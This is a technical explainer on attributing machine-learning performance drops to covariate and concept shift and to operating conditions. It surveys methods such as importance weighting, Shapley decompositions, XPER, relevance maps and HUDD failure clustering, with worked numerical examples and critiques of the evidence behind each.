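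Next the analyst estimates how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed. No such city exists to test the model on, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the examples from the source, a method called importance weighting. Night images are three times as common in the target (60% against 20%), so each gets a weight of 3. Day images are half as common (40% against 80%), so each gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted error rate under the old labelling rule is 0.2 × 3 × 15% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% = 11%.

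For complicated inputs the frequencies are unknown, and the researchers obtain the weights from classifiers. They pool the examples from both settings and train a classifier to guess which setting each one came from. With equal numbers from the two cities, a good classifier that sees only the lighting will give a night image a 75% probability of coming from the target. These are odds of 3 to 1, so the weight is 3. A mechanism with parents needs two classifiers, one that sees the variable and its parents and one that sees only the parents. The weight is the first classifier's odds divided by the second's:

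$$w_i=\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x_i,\text{parents})}{P(\text{source}\mid x_i,\text{parents})}\bigg/\frac{P(\text{target}\mid\text{parents})}{P(\text{source}\mid\text{parents})}$$

If several mechanisms change together, the analyst multiplies their weights.

Let $\mathrm{Val}(C)$ be the estimated change in loss when only the mechanisms in the set $C$ shift to their target versions. The share of mechanism $d$, out of $n$ candidates, is its Shapley value:

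$$\mathrm{Attr}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{C\not\ni d}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Val}(C\cup\{d\})-\mathrm{Val}(C)\big)$$

The sum runs over all sets that don't contain $d$, and the formula averages what $d$ adds over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change. (Shapley values are better known as scores for a model's input features, which is a different use.)

In the example, let L be the change in lighting and Y the change in labelling. L alone lowers performance by 4 points, Y alone by 6, and both together by 14. L adds 4 points to the drop if it comes first and 14 − 6 = 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. Y adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 − 4 = 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. The shares add up to 14 points because the rule splits the interaction of 4 points equally between L and Y.

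A mechanism gets no share of the drop if it stayed the same or changed without affecting performance. A change that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 sets to evaluate, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for larger graphs.

One of their experiments shows how much the shares depend on the model. They trained two networks to sort images of handwritten digits into low and high ones, with colours that usually matched the correct answer. They trained the first in the ordinary way, and it relied on the colours. They trained the second with a technique that discourages such shortcuts. They then changed how often colour and answer matched. The attribution method assigned this change the whole drop in the first network's performance and almost none of the drop in the second's.

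### Moving a model from the Midwest to the South

In a test on hospital records, the researchers trained a model on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest to predict whether intensive care patients would die. They then applied it to four hospitals in the South, as if only 250 records from there were available. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance in such transfers, so they made the problem harder by undersampling older patients in the Midwest, making patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to be included in the training data.

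The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to differences in patients' ages. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data and trained a new model. Its performance in the South was 10.8% better, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Adding these patients worked better than retraining on both regions' data or on the few Southern records alone.

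The result confirms that the method can detect an age shift that the researchers had partly created. It is weaker evidence that 29.5% is the right share. The 36.6% is not a check on that figure, because it comes from a new model with different weights, while the attribution concerns the old one.

Shares estimated from small samples can also be very inaccurate. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the correct share for concept shift was 0.169. The typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 examples, which is as large as the share itself, and fell to about 0.04 with 50,000.

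### One drop, two causal graphs

The shares also depend on the direction of the arrows. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts $Y$ as $f(x)=\phi x$, where the loss is the squared error. In one version of their example, $Y$ causes $X$. $Y$ varies around a mean with variance 1, and $X$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In the other version, $X$ causes $Y$ in the same way. Each time, the mean of the cause moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ and nothing else changes. The increase in loss is the same in both versions:

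$$\Delta=(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

When $\phi=0.5$ and the mean moves from 0 to 4, the loss rises by 4. The mechanism for whichever variable is the cause, $X$ or $Y$, accounts for the whole increase.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot, in general, infer the direction of the arrow from the data, even though the two versions produce somewhat different data. A single dataset can support two attributions. Suppose $Y$ is the severity of an illness and $X$ is a blood measurement that rises with it. The patients in the target hospital are sicker, and the illness affects the measurement just as it did before. With the correct arrow, from severity to measurement, the severity of the patients' illness accounts for the entire increase of 4.

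Suppose the analyst draws the arrow the wrong way, from measurement to severity. The higher measurements alone add no error, because $0.5x$ was the best possible prediction at every measurement in the source hospital. But the average severity at any given measurement has also risen by 2, and this accounts for the full increase of 4 in the error. The analyst would conclude that the relation between measurement and illness had changed and might look for a fault in the laboratory.

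The data give a hint about which graph is correct, since the correct one needs one changed mechanism and the wrong one needs two. An analyst who assumes that few mechanisms change at once can prefer the graph that needs one, but knowing how the illness affects the blood is a better reason to choose it.

### Explanations without a full graph

Few hospitals could draw a reliable causal graph of every diagnosis in their records. The method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) needs only a rough order, with baseline variables $W$ such as age and sex first, other variables $Z$ such as diagnoses second, and the outcome last. It divides the drop into one part for each stage. Because the order is fixed, any interaction counts toward the later stage, as it did when concept shift got 10 points in the two-term formula.

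They then look for the variables responsible within the second and third stages. For the second stage, they imagine that only the diagnoses in a subset $s$ shift to their target frequencies, while the remaining diagnoses depend on those in $s$ as they did in the source. The value of the subset is how well this imagined shift reproduces the actual changes in loss:

$$v(s)=1-\frac{E_1\left[(\Delta_s(W)-\Delta(W))^2\right]}{E_1\left[\Delta(W)^2\right]}$$

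Here $\Delta(W)$ is the change in loss for patients with baseline characteristics $W$ when all the diagnoses shift, and $\Delta_s(W)$ is the change when only those in $s$ do. A value of 1 means the subset accounts for the change in every group of patients. Shapley values then divide the credit among the individual diagnoses. The result is a share of explained variation, so it can't be read as a number of accuracy points.

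Feng and colleagues also give confidence intervals. Errors in the fitted weights and losses bias a simple estimate, so the researchers add terms that cancel most of this bias. In their simulations, the corrected 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time once there was enough data. Intervals from the simple estimates did not reach this rate.

One test of the method used a model that predicts whether patients will soon return to hospital. The model's accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mostly because of covariate shift. Nearly every diagnosis was significantly more or less common among the heart-failure patients, so comparing frequencies did little to explain the drop. The method singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this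 plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients had reported using such substances at some time. The confidence intervals showed there was too little data to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

An average drop can hide a much larger one in part of the population. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT to test for badly affected subgroups. Users first choose the smallest subgroup size they care about and the largest drop they will tolerate. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether its drop exceeds the limit. Using the same data for both would make chance variation look like a real drop. If the test finds a drop above the limit, a second round of tests checks whether a shift in one or a few variables is enough to explain it.

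A model for predicting returns to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. It lost 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. For both covariate and concept shift, the tests pointed most strongly to the number of earlier emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this error, which retraining the model would not have fixed, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

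In one simulation with 8,000 examples from each setting, SHIFT detected a real concept shift in a subgroup only 56% of the time. Two standard tests did worse, at 26% and 6%, but a team still can't conclude from a negative SHIFT result that no shift occurred. The second round of tests also flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the sample was too small.

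The choice of candidate variables also affects the answer. Both groups of researchers studied models that predict who has public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and applied to Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that annual income contributed most to the concept shift, while Singh and colleagues found that demographic variables could explain it. But Feng and colleagues had put age, sex and race among the baseline variables, for which their method computes no individual shares, so it could not have given Singh and colleagues' answer.

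### Correcting the old model with a few features

A third approach starts from the repair. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model and look for the smallest correction that makes it work in the target. Their method, SGShift, adds a weighted sum of the features to the old model's output $h_S(x)$ and fits the weights $\delta$ to the target data:

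$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_S(x_i)+x_i^\top\delta,\;y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The features with nonzero weights are the proposed explanation. One version of the method guards against false discoveries with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that have the same correlations as the real features but no connection of their own to the outcome. This version selects a real feature only if that feature's correction is clearly larger than its copy's.

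In simulations that changed the role of a few features, this version ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one in 86% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset and models. The figure for three other methods was 64% to 83%. On real health data, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance by correcting for fewer than a third of the features. For a model of COVID-19 hospitalisation from before the Omicron variant, the most important correction reduced the weight of respiratory failure, which agrees with medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease.

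Lyu and colleagues also tried reweighting the data to correct for covariate shift. This recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, so they conclude that covariate shift alone cannot explain the drops. That conclusion is probably too strong, because reweighting can also fail for lack of data, which they suggest happened here. A small correction that works doesn't prove that concept shift occurred either. If the old model was always wrong about some rare kind of patient, it will need correcting once such patients become common, even if the illness affects them as before. Another version of SGShift is designed to account for this by fitting a second correction that applies in both settings.

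### When the two settings barely overlap

This is hardest when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. Importance weighting can make rare images count for more, but it cannot replace missing ones. Suppose one in 1,000 source images shows fog, and 30% of target images do. Each foggy source image then gets a weight of 300, so in a sample of 10,000 source images, 10 foggy ones would determine 30% of the estimate. If the sample had no foggy images, it would contain no information about how the network would perform in fog under the source's labelling rule.

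Chen and Xia (2026) give a more fundamental version of this objection in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The source distribution does not determine how inputs relate to answers for inputs that never occur in it. Any relation for those inputs is consistent with the source, so a measure of concept shift that averages over the target's inputs can take arbitrary values when the target includes them.

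When the source data doesn't cover the new conditions, an analyst might fit a model of the loss to that data and extrapolate. In a new pair of cities, the first has no fog and an error rate of 7%. In the second, 30% of the images are foggy, and the error rate is 9% in clear air and 40% in fog, for an average of 18.3%. Suppose the true error rate in fog under the old labelling rule would be 38%, but the fitted loss model, which was fitted only to clear images, predicts 10%.

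| | With the true 38% | With the extrapolated 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Concept shift | 2.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Total | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |

The total is correct either way, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. The team would blame the labelling rule for a drop caused mostly by fog.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) shows a similar confusion in another family of methods, which train a model on each dataset, test it on the other and treat the extra error as a sign that the relation between input and answer differs. Oda kept this relation fixed, so there was no concept shift, and moved the inputs of the two datasets apart. The score still rose from 0.001 to 0.346, because each model made errors on inputs unlike those it had learned from. This experiment doesn't refute the two-term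 decomposition, which compares losses of a single fixed model. But it shows how large extrapolation errors can become, and the decomposition is subject to such errors wherever its estimates rely on extrapolation.

Oda's alternative, the conditional Jensen-Shannon discrepancy (CJSD), avoids extrapolation. It pools the two datasets and trains two classifiers to guess which one each example came from. One sees only the input, and the other also sees the correct answer. With $S$ for the dataset and CE for the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a classifier predicts on examples held out from training, the discrepancy is:

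$$D=\mathrm{CE}(S\mid X)-\mathrm{CE}(S\mid X,Y)$$

If only the inputs have shifted, the answer adds no information about the dataset, and $D$ is zero. In the experiment where the other score reached 0.346, $D$ stayed within 0.002 of zero. $D$ can also detect changes that don't show up in the inputs. Oda swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the data, and CJSD clearly detected the swap, but measures that compared only the inputs did not.

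CJSD can't detect concept shift where the settings don't overlap. If all the foggy images come from the second city, the first classifier can identify their source once it has learned to recognise fog. Knowing the answer then doesn't help identify the source, so $D$ is zero for these images even if the labelling rule has changed. Oda acknowledges this and recommends withholding judgement when the inputs alone identify the dataset too well. CJSD also doesn't use the deployed model's errors, so it can't determine how many points of a drop are due to concept shift.

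Chen and Xia instead define covariate shift and concept shift in a way that doesn't require the source and target to overlap. They match the source's inputs to the target's with the least total movement, a technique called optimal transport, and add a term that makes the matching unique. Covariate shift is the average distance between matched inputs, plus the added term. Concept shift is the average distance between the answers to matched inputs. Together, the two quantities give an upper limit on the error in the target.

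But the new concept shift measures something different from the old one. Suppose the correct answer equals the input in both settings. If the source's inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the target's between 2 and 3, matched inputs are 2 apart on average, and so are their answers. The new definition gives a concept shift of 2, although the labelling rule never changed. An engineer can use this number to estimate how large the error might get, but not to find out whether a change in the labelling rule caused the drop.

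Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance under Distribution Shift*, restrict the question to inputs that both settings share. With $E_s$ for the average over a shared distribution of inputs, the drop has three parts:

$$E_1[Z_1]-E_0[Z_0]=\big(E_s[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big)+E_s[Z_1-Z_0]+\big(E_1[Z_1]-E_s[Z_1]\big)$$

The first part of the drop comes from moving from the source's inputs to the shared ones, the second from concept shift on the shared inputs, and the third from moving from the shared inputs to the target's, including those the source lacks. Each part uses answers only from a setting where such inputs occur, so no extrapolation is needed.

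In the fog example, the clear images are the shared ones. If they are otherwise alike in the two cities, the first part is 0, concept shift is 9 − 7 = 2 points, and the third part is 18.3 − 9 = 9.3 points. Some of the 9.3 points could come from the new labelling rule, if it causes more errors in fog than in clear air. The method leaves this open, which is more defensible than relying on the 10.4 points from extrapolation.

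Here the team can settle the question by having someone label a sample of the second city's foggy images under the old rule, which provides the missing 38% directly. This doesn't work when the world has changed, because a hospital can't find out how its Omicron patients would have fared with an earlier variant.

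## What do feature relevance scores say about a failure?

Shapley values can divide up a single prediction as well as a drop in performance. Engineers call the share of a prediction assigned to each input a relevance score. They also use that name for how much an input feature improves a performance measure, and for how much an operating condition contributes to the model's error. The same variable can score high on one of these three measures and zero on another.

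Suppose a car's software estimates its stopping distance from its speed. Its makers fitted it on dry roads, and it has no input for rain:

| | True distance | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, dry road | 20 m | 20 m | 0 m |
| Fast, dry road | 40 m | 40 m | 0 m |
| Slow, wet road | 26 m | 20 m | 6 m |
| Fast, wet road | 46 m | 40 m | 6 m |

The estimate depends only on speed, and speed makes it useful. If the four cases are equally common, giving the software a randomly chosen car's speed instead of its own car's speed would raise its average error from 3 metres to 11.5. But speed doesn't explain the original 3-metre average error, which is the same for slow and fast cars. The wet road accounts for all of that error, although it has no effect on the output. An engineer who started with the most relevant input would therefore inspect the speed sensor and find no fault.

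### Dividing performance among the features

SHAP, a widely used method, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. It doesn't use the correct answer, so its scores are the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) introduced XPER (explainable performance), a method that instead divides a performance measure among the features.

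XPER needs a value for every subset $S$ of the features. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the correct answer and $G$ a score for one case, defined so that its average over all cases is the performance measure. The value of $S$ is:

$$v(S)=E_{y,x_S}\Big[E_{x_{\bar S}}\big[G\big(y;f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\big)\big]\Big]$$

The features in $S$ keep their real values. The rest, $\bar S$, take their values from other cases chosen at random, so they carry no information about this one. When $S$ contains all the features, the value is the model's actual performance. When $S$ is empty, the value is a benchmark, which is the performance the same model would have if its inputs were unrelated to the answer. The Shapley rule divides the difference between these two values among the features.

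The paper's main application is a model that predicts which borrowers will default on a car loan. The data covers 7,440 loans, a fifth of which ended in default. Performance is measured by the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repaid. The model's AUC on test data was 0.752, and XPER divided the 0.252 above the benchmark of 0.5, the AUC from guessing, among ten features. The amount borrowed accounted for about 40% of this and the borrower's time in their current job for 18%. The price of the car had more than twice as large a share under SHAP as under XPER, so it contributed more to the predictions than to the model's performance.

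XPER can also explain a single case. Long job tenure lowers a borrower's predicted risk, so tenure gets a positive score if the borrower repays and a negative score if the borrower defaults, because it then made the prediction worse. In the paper, sorting borrowers into two groups by such scores and fitting a separate model to each raised the AUC to 0.912. That gain is doubtful in practice, because the scores depend on whether the borrower defaulted, which a lender doesn't know when someone applies.

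The features' shares depend on the performance measure. In *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”*, Hué, Hurlin and colleagues report that the car's price reduced the fraction of defaulters the model caught but increased the fraction of its default predictions that were correct. They also retrained the model on data with different default rates. Its AUC was nearly the same at 5% as at 30%, but the features' shares were quite different.

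They also simulated two reasons why a model might do worse on new data than on its training data. In one simulation, the decision trees were too deep and had memorised noise, and in the other, one of the three features varied more in the new data. The AUC fell both times. Each feature's share of the performance stayed about the same with the overly deep trees, but when the data changed, the share of the changed feature rose and the others fell. Stable shares therefore suggest a problem with the model, while altered shares suggest a change in the data. This is only a hint, because each simulation had a single fault, and a change that weakened every feature equally would also leave the shares stable.

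A score of zero can also be misleading. Suppose the stopping-distance software adds 10 metres for every car whose number plate ends in an even digit, which raises the average error from 3 metres to 5. XPER still gives the plate a score of zero, because swapping plates between cars leaves the average error at 5 metres. The score means only that the plate carries no useful information. The engineer should still remove the plate from the model, because using it increases the error.

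### Scoring the conditions instead

XPER scores only the features that a model receives, and rain was not one of them. To score operating conditions, an engineer can record them alongside the model's errors and fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, that predicts the errors from the conditions. For a pedestrian detector, each record might contain the time of day, the fog density, the exposure time and whether the detector missed the person. After checking the surrogate on held-out records, the engineer scores each condition by how much the surrogate relies on it. Bahr and colleagues chose the brightness and tilt of every image, but recorded conditions tend to occur together, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

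Headlight glare, for instance, comes mostly at night. Suppose half of all images are from the night, 80% of those have glare, and no daytime image does. The detector misses 25% of pedestrians when there is glare and 5% when there isn't, whatever the hour. The miss rate is then 5% by day and 21% at night. These are the shares of the variation in the miss rate that each condition could receive:

| How the engineer computes the score | Night | Glare |
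|---|---|---|
| Glare was not recorded | 67% | none |
| Refit the surrogate without each condition | 33% | 67% |
| Keep the surrogate and swap values between images | 0% | 100% |

If nobody recorded glare, the scores attribute its effect to night. If both conditions were recorded, refitting the surrogate with and without each one divides the effect between them. Glare alone explains all the variation and night alone explains 67%, so averaging over the two orders in which they can be added gives night 33%, although darkness without glare causes no extra misses. Swapping values, as XPER does, gives night a score of zero, because a surrogate with access to both conditions can rely on glare alone. Hué and colleagues prefer swapping partly because leaving out a variable can bias the refitted model.

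But the surrogate can learn that night is harmless only from night images without glare, which make up a tenth of the data. A set of 200 images with one pedestrian each would contain about 20 of these, with one expected miss. Three misses could easily happen by chance, and they would make darkness seem to add 10 points to the miss rate. An engineer deciding whether to buy an anti-glare lens should collect more night images without glare before trusting either score.

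### When someone turns off the light

A surrogate's feature relevance scores aren't useful if it can't predict errors on new data. Shaowang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems*, using surveillance videos from the public VIRAT collection. They used an object detector, YOLOv3, to count the people in three scenes, then fitted decision trees to predict from colour, brightness and the amount of edges whether each count was correct, too low or too high. With the three classes weighted equally, the trees were right 49% to 81% of the time on the training frames, but only 32% to 34% of the time on the test frames, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the trees had learned patterns that held only for frames close together in time and space.

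The researchers' main argument concerns relevance maps, which are heatmaps of how much each pixel influenced an output. Suppose a camera tracks the furniture in a room, and the detector suddenly finds fewer objects because someone switched off the light. A relevance map has a value for every pixel in every frame, but none of these values measures the light, and they also change when something moves or blocks the view. The researchers argue that linking a change in the maps to the lighting could be very hard or impossible.

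They propose logging a few physical signals instead, such as the average brightness of each frame, as well as the number of objects detected. Both drop when the light goes off. A regression discontinuity design uses this drop to estimate the light's effect, assuming that the measurements would have changed smoothly if the light had stayed on. The analyst compares the frames just before the drop with those just after it. If the detector found six pieces of furniture before and two after, the estimated effect is a loss of four. Slow changes, such as sunlight moving across the room, have little effect over a few frames.

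In the VIRAT videos, the detector's errors were concentrated in cluttered areas with sharp edges, where it counted too many people, and in obstructed or poorly lit areas, where it counted too few. In one sequence, a group walked into a dark part of the scene, and the share of frames with a correct count fell along with the brightness around them.

This supports the idea only weakly, because it is a single sequence and the group entered the shadow gradually, without the sharp change the design requires. Their position also changed as they walked, so darkness may not have been the only cause. The light switch was a thought experiment, and the study did not test whether a relevance map would have failed to show its effect. VizEx, the system that would run such analyses, had not yet been built.

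The method also needs a measure of error. The researchers suggest that a user without correct labels could track something like the number of detections instead. But if the last person in a room turns off the light and leaves, brightness and the number of people detected fall together even though the model has made no error. A team could rule this out by checking some frames on both sides of each jump by hand.

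### Do relevance maps help people find the cause?

A relevance map can suggest a cause that nobody has tested. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a network misclassifying a tiger shark as a hammerhead, with a heatmap that highlights the shark's tail. A user might infer that the tail looks like a hammerhead's. That may be right, but testing it requires altering the tail and checking whether the prediction changes.

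The most direct evidence on whether relevance maps help people comes from a large experiment in realistic situations, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). None of the methods tested helped people understand failure cases. The maps were about as faithful to the model in the situations where they helped as in those where they didn't, so making them more faithful might not solve the problem. This may be because a map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what in that part mattered. With the shark, the user would still not know whether the network responded to the tail's shape, its colour or the water behind it.

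Other recent user studies gave participants easier tasks. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which of two objects a heatmap focused on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether a map gave them enough information and made them trust the model. A map could score well in both studies without helping anyone find the cause of an error.

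There is also evidence that the maps can be misleading. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In a second, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first set learned to rely on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. The researchers then made maps with five methods. The presence of a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted the watermark area, while the network's training set explained at most 3%.

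An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the network relied on it. Some of the highlighting may still have been accurate, because even networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them. But the engineer couldn't tell from the maps whether the watermark was causing this small disturbance or serving as a learned shortcut, and the two need different repairs. Testing the networks on pictures where the watermark was uninformative did show which it was.

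Saliency maps might help detect wrong outputs even if they can't be used to explain them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They used 303,768 decisions per network from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the detector's AUC at any site.

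For one network, adding the map's concentration on the chest made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the original hospital, among the network's positive findings of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often. In Hanoi they were right more often than the others, the opposite of the detector's rule. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice more in a map. Adding it did improve the detection of missed findings, by up to 0.052, when the researchers refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital. But a hospital with such labels can also measure the network's errors directly.

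Relevance scores have worked better when the features have a clear meaning. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a tool that detects faults in the code of neural networks and uses SHAP to rank properties of the program as possible causes. It ranked the true cause first for four of seven faults and in the top five for six. A property of the code gives a programmer something specific to change, but the sample was very small and no programmers took part in the study.

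An engineer can also trace an error back to the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. They report that the method identified training examples that caused mistakes and revealed shortcuts that ordinary relevance maps had missed. An engineer can test such an explanation by removing or correcting those images, retraining the network and checking whether the error disappears.

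## Can a network's activations show which condition lies behind its failures?

Engineers can only test or score the conditions they have thought of. They tend to start with those that make it hard for people to see, such as fog and darkness, but a network may have trouble with different ones. In their SAFECOMP position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out that people define the operational design domain (ODD) in human terms, such as weather and road layout, whereas a neural network works with arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, the detector YOLOv5 identified a painting on the side of a building as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

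Ryan and McDermid think that a more detailed ODD and more training data would close some of these gaps but could create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it works, then compare the result with the ODD. They are unsure how feasible this is. One difficulty is translating the network's internal values into a description that a safety engineer can use.

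One approach is to group failures by the network's activations. If fog and low sun disturb a detector in different ways, the failures they cause may show different activation patterns. An engineer could then find groups of related failures without naming the conditions in advance.

### Tracing an output back through the layers

A neuron's activation doesn't show how much the neuron affected the output, since even a very active neuron has little influence if its outgoing weights are close to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives every neuron a relevance score that takes the weights into account. It starts with the network's score for the class it chose and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it.

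Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}^+$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. If $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, the relevance of neuron $i$ is:

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}R_k$$

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, two hidden neurons called A and B, and one output. The first input is 2 and the second is 1:

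| | Weight to A | Weight to B |
|---|---|---|
| First input (2) | 1 | 3 |
| Second input (1) | 2 | −4 |

A's activation is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and B's is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If A's output weight is 2 and B's is 1, the output is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

Of this 10, A contributed 8 and B contributed 2, so their relevance scores are 8 and 2. Each input contributed 2 to A, so each receives 4, half of A's relevance. Only the first input has a positive weight to B, so it receives all of B's 2. The first input therefore has a relevance of 6 and the second has 4, which again add up to 10.

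These scores don't predict what would happen if an input changed. Removing the second input would lower A's activation to 2 and raise B's to 6, so the output would still be 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 10. The second input nevertheless has a relevance of 4, because this version of the rule leaves out the negative weight through which that input lowered B's activation.

### Grouping failures with similar relevance

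In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) present HUDD, a method that uses LRP to sort a network's failures into groups. They developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. One of IEE's systems uses a neural network to determine which way a driver is looking.

HUDD runs LRP on every test image that the network got wrong and stores a relevance score for every neuron. The scores for one layer form a relevance map. In one layer of AlexNet, the architecture of five of the six networks in the study, a map has 169 × 256 = 43,264 scores. HUDD rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their maps. It uses maps of inner layers because these layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such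 as the background.

Next, HUDD groups the images by hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. To choose the number of clusters $n$, HUDD computes a score from the average distance $d_j$ between the images in each cluster $j$ and that cluster's share $s_j$ of all the failures:

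$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j d_j$$

The score falls as the number of clusters grows, and HUDD picks the number beyond which it hardly falls further. It does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest score. That layer may not group the failures best, because dividing by $n$ favours layers with many clusters and distances tend to be smaller in layers with fewer neurons.

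Finally, an engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what those images have in common. The gaze network failed on 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. At five images per cluster, the engineer has to look at only 80.

In some of the gaze clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the eye was looking almost exactly along the border between two directions, such as top centre and top right. One cluster contained eyes that looked straight ahead, which the network could not classify correctly because straight ahead wasn't among its eight possible directions. More training images might help with the borderline cases, but eyes that look straight ahead require a ninth class.

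### Do the clusters match real conditions?

Simulators generated the images for four of the six networks, so the researchers knew settings such as the head angle and the brightness of the light for each one. If the failures in a cluster share a cause, at least one of these settings should vary less within the cluster than among all failures. The reduction for a setting $p$ in cluster $C$ is:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p\text{ in }C)}{\mathrm{Var}(p\text{ in all failures})}$$

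If the head angle has a variance of 400 among all failures and 100 within a cluster, the reduction is 75%.

The researchers also applied a stricter check. Before looking at the clusters, they listed settings likely to cause errors and the values at which they expected trouble. A cluster passed if the variance of one of these settings fell by at least half and the cluster's average for that setting was near or beyond one of the listed values.

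| Network | Failures | Clusters | Variance of some setting at least halved | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 100% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 57% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 100% | 15 of 17 |
| Positions of facial features | 1,554 | 71 | 96% | not tested |

(The paper gives 16 clusters for the gaze network in one place and counts 15 in another.)

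The 100% for gaze direction is good evidence that the images in each of those clusters have something in common. The clusters average over 300 images, and the variance of a setting would almost never halve by chance in so large a group. The 96% in the last row is much weaker evidence. Its clusters average 22 images, and the researchers checked 54 coordinates for each. If the coordinates were normally distributed and unrelated, more than three quarters of randomly formed groups of 22 would pass. The coordinates actually move together as the head turns, so fewer would pass, but the study doesn't report a rate for random groups.

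The stricter check is also easier to pass than it sounds, because half of all possible gaze angles count as near a border. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average counted as near one if it was within 11.25 degrees of it.

Because the researchers chose the suspicious values in advance, a cluster can pass this check only if it matches a condition that people already suspected. The two head-pose clusters that failed are more interesting because their images showed faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in greyscale and did not occur in the training images. Nobody had listed teeth as a condition, so this is the kind of gap that Ryan and McDermid want to find. The researchers inferred from the pictures that the teeth caused the errors, but they didn't test this.

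HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new images for retraining. It picks those with relevance maps closest to a known failure, and engineers label only these. Retraining on them raised the facial-feature network's accuracy from 45.0% to 75.2%, the largest gain in the study, but the same number of randomly chosen new images raised it to 73.8%. The new images showed two faces the network had not seen, which probably helped more than the clusters did. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two simpler methods by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

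### Similar processing is not a shared cause

Similar relevance maps show that the network processed a group of failures in a similar way, but only a controlled test of a condition can establish that the condition caused them.

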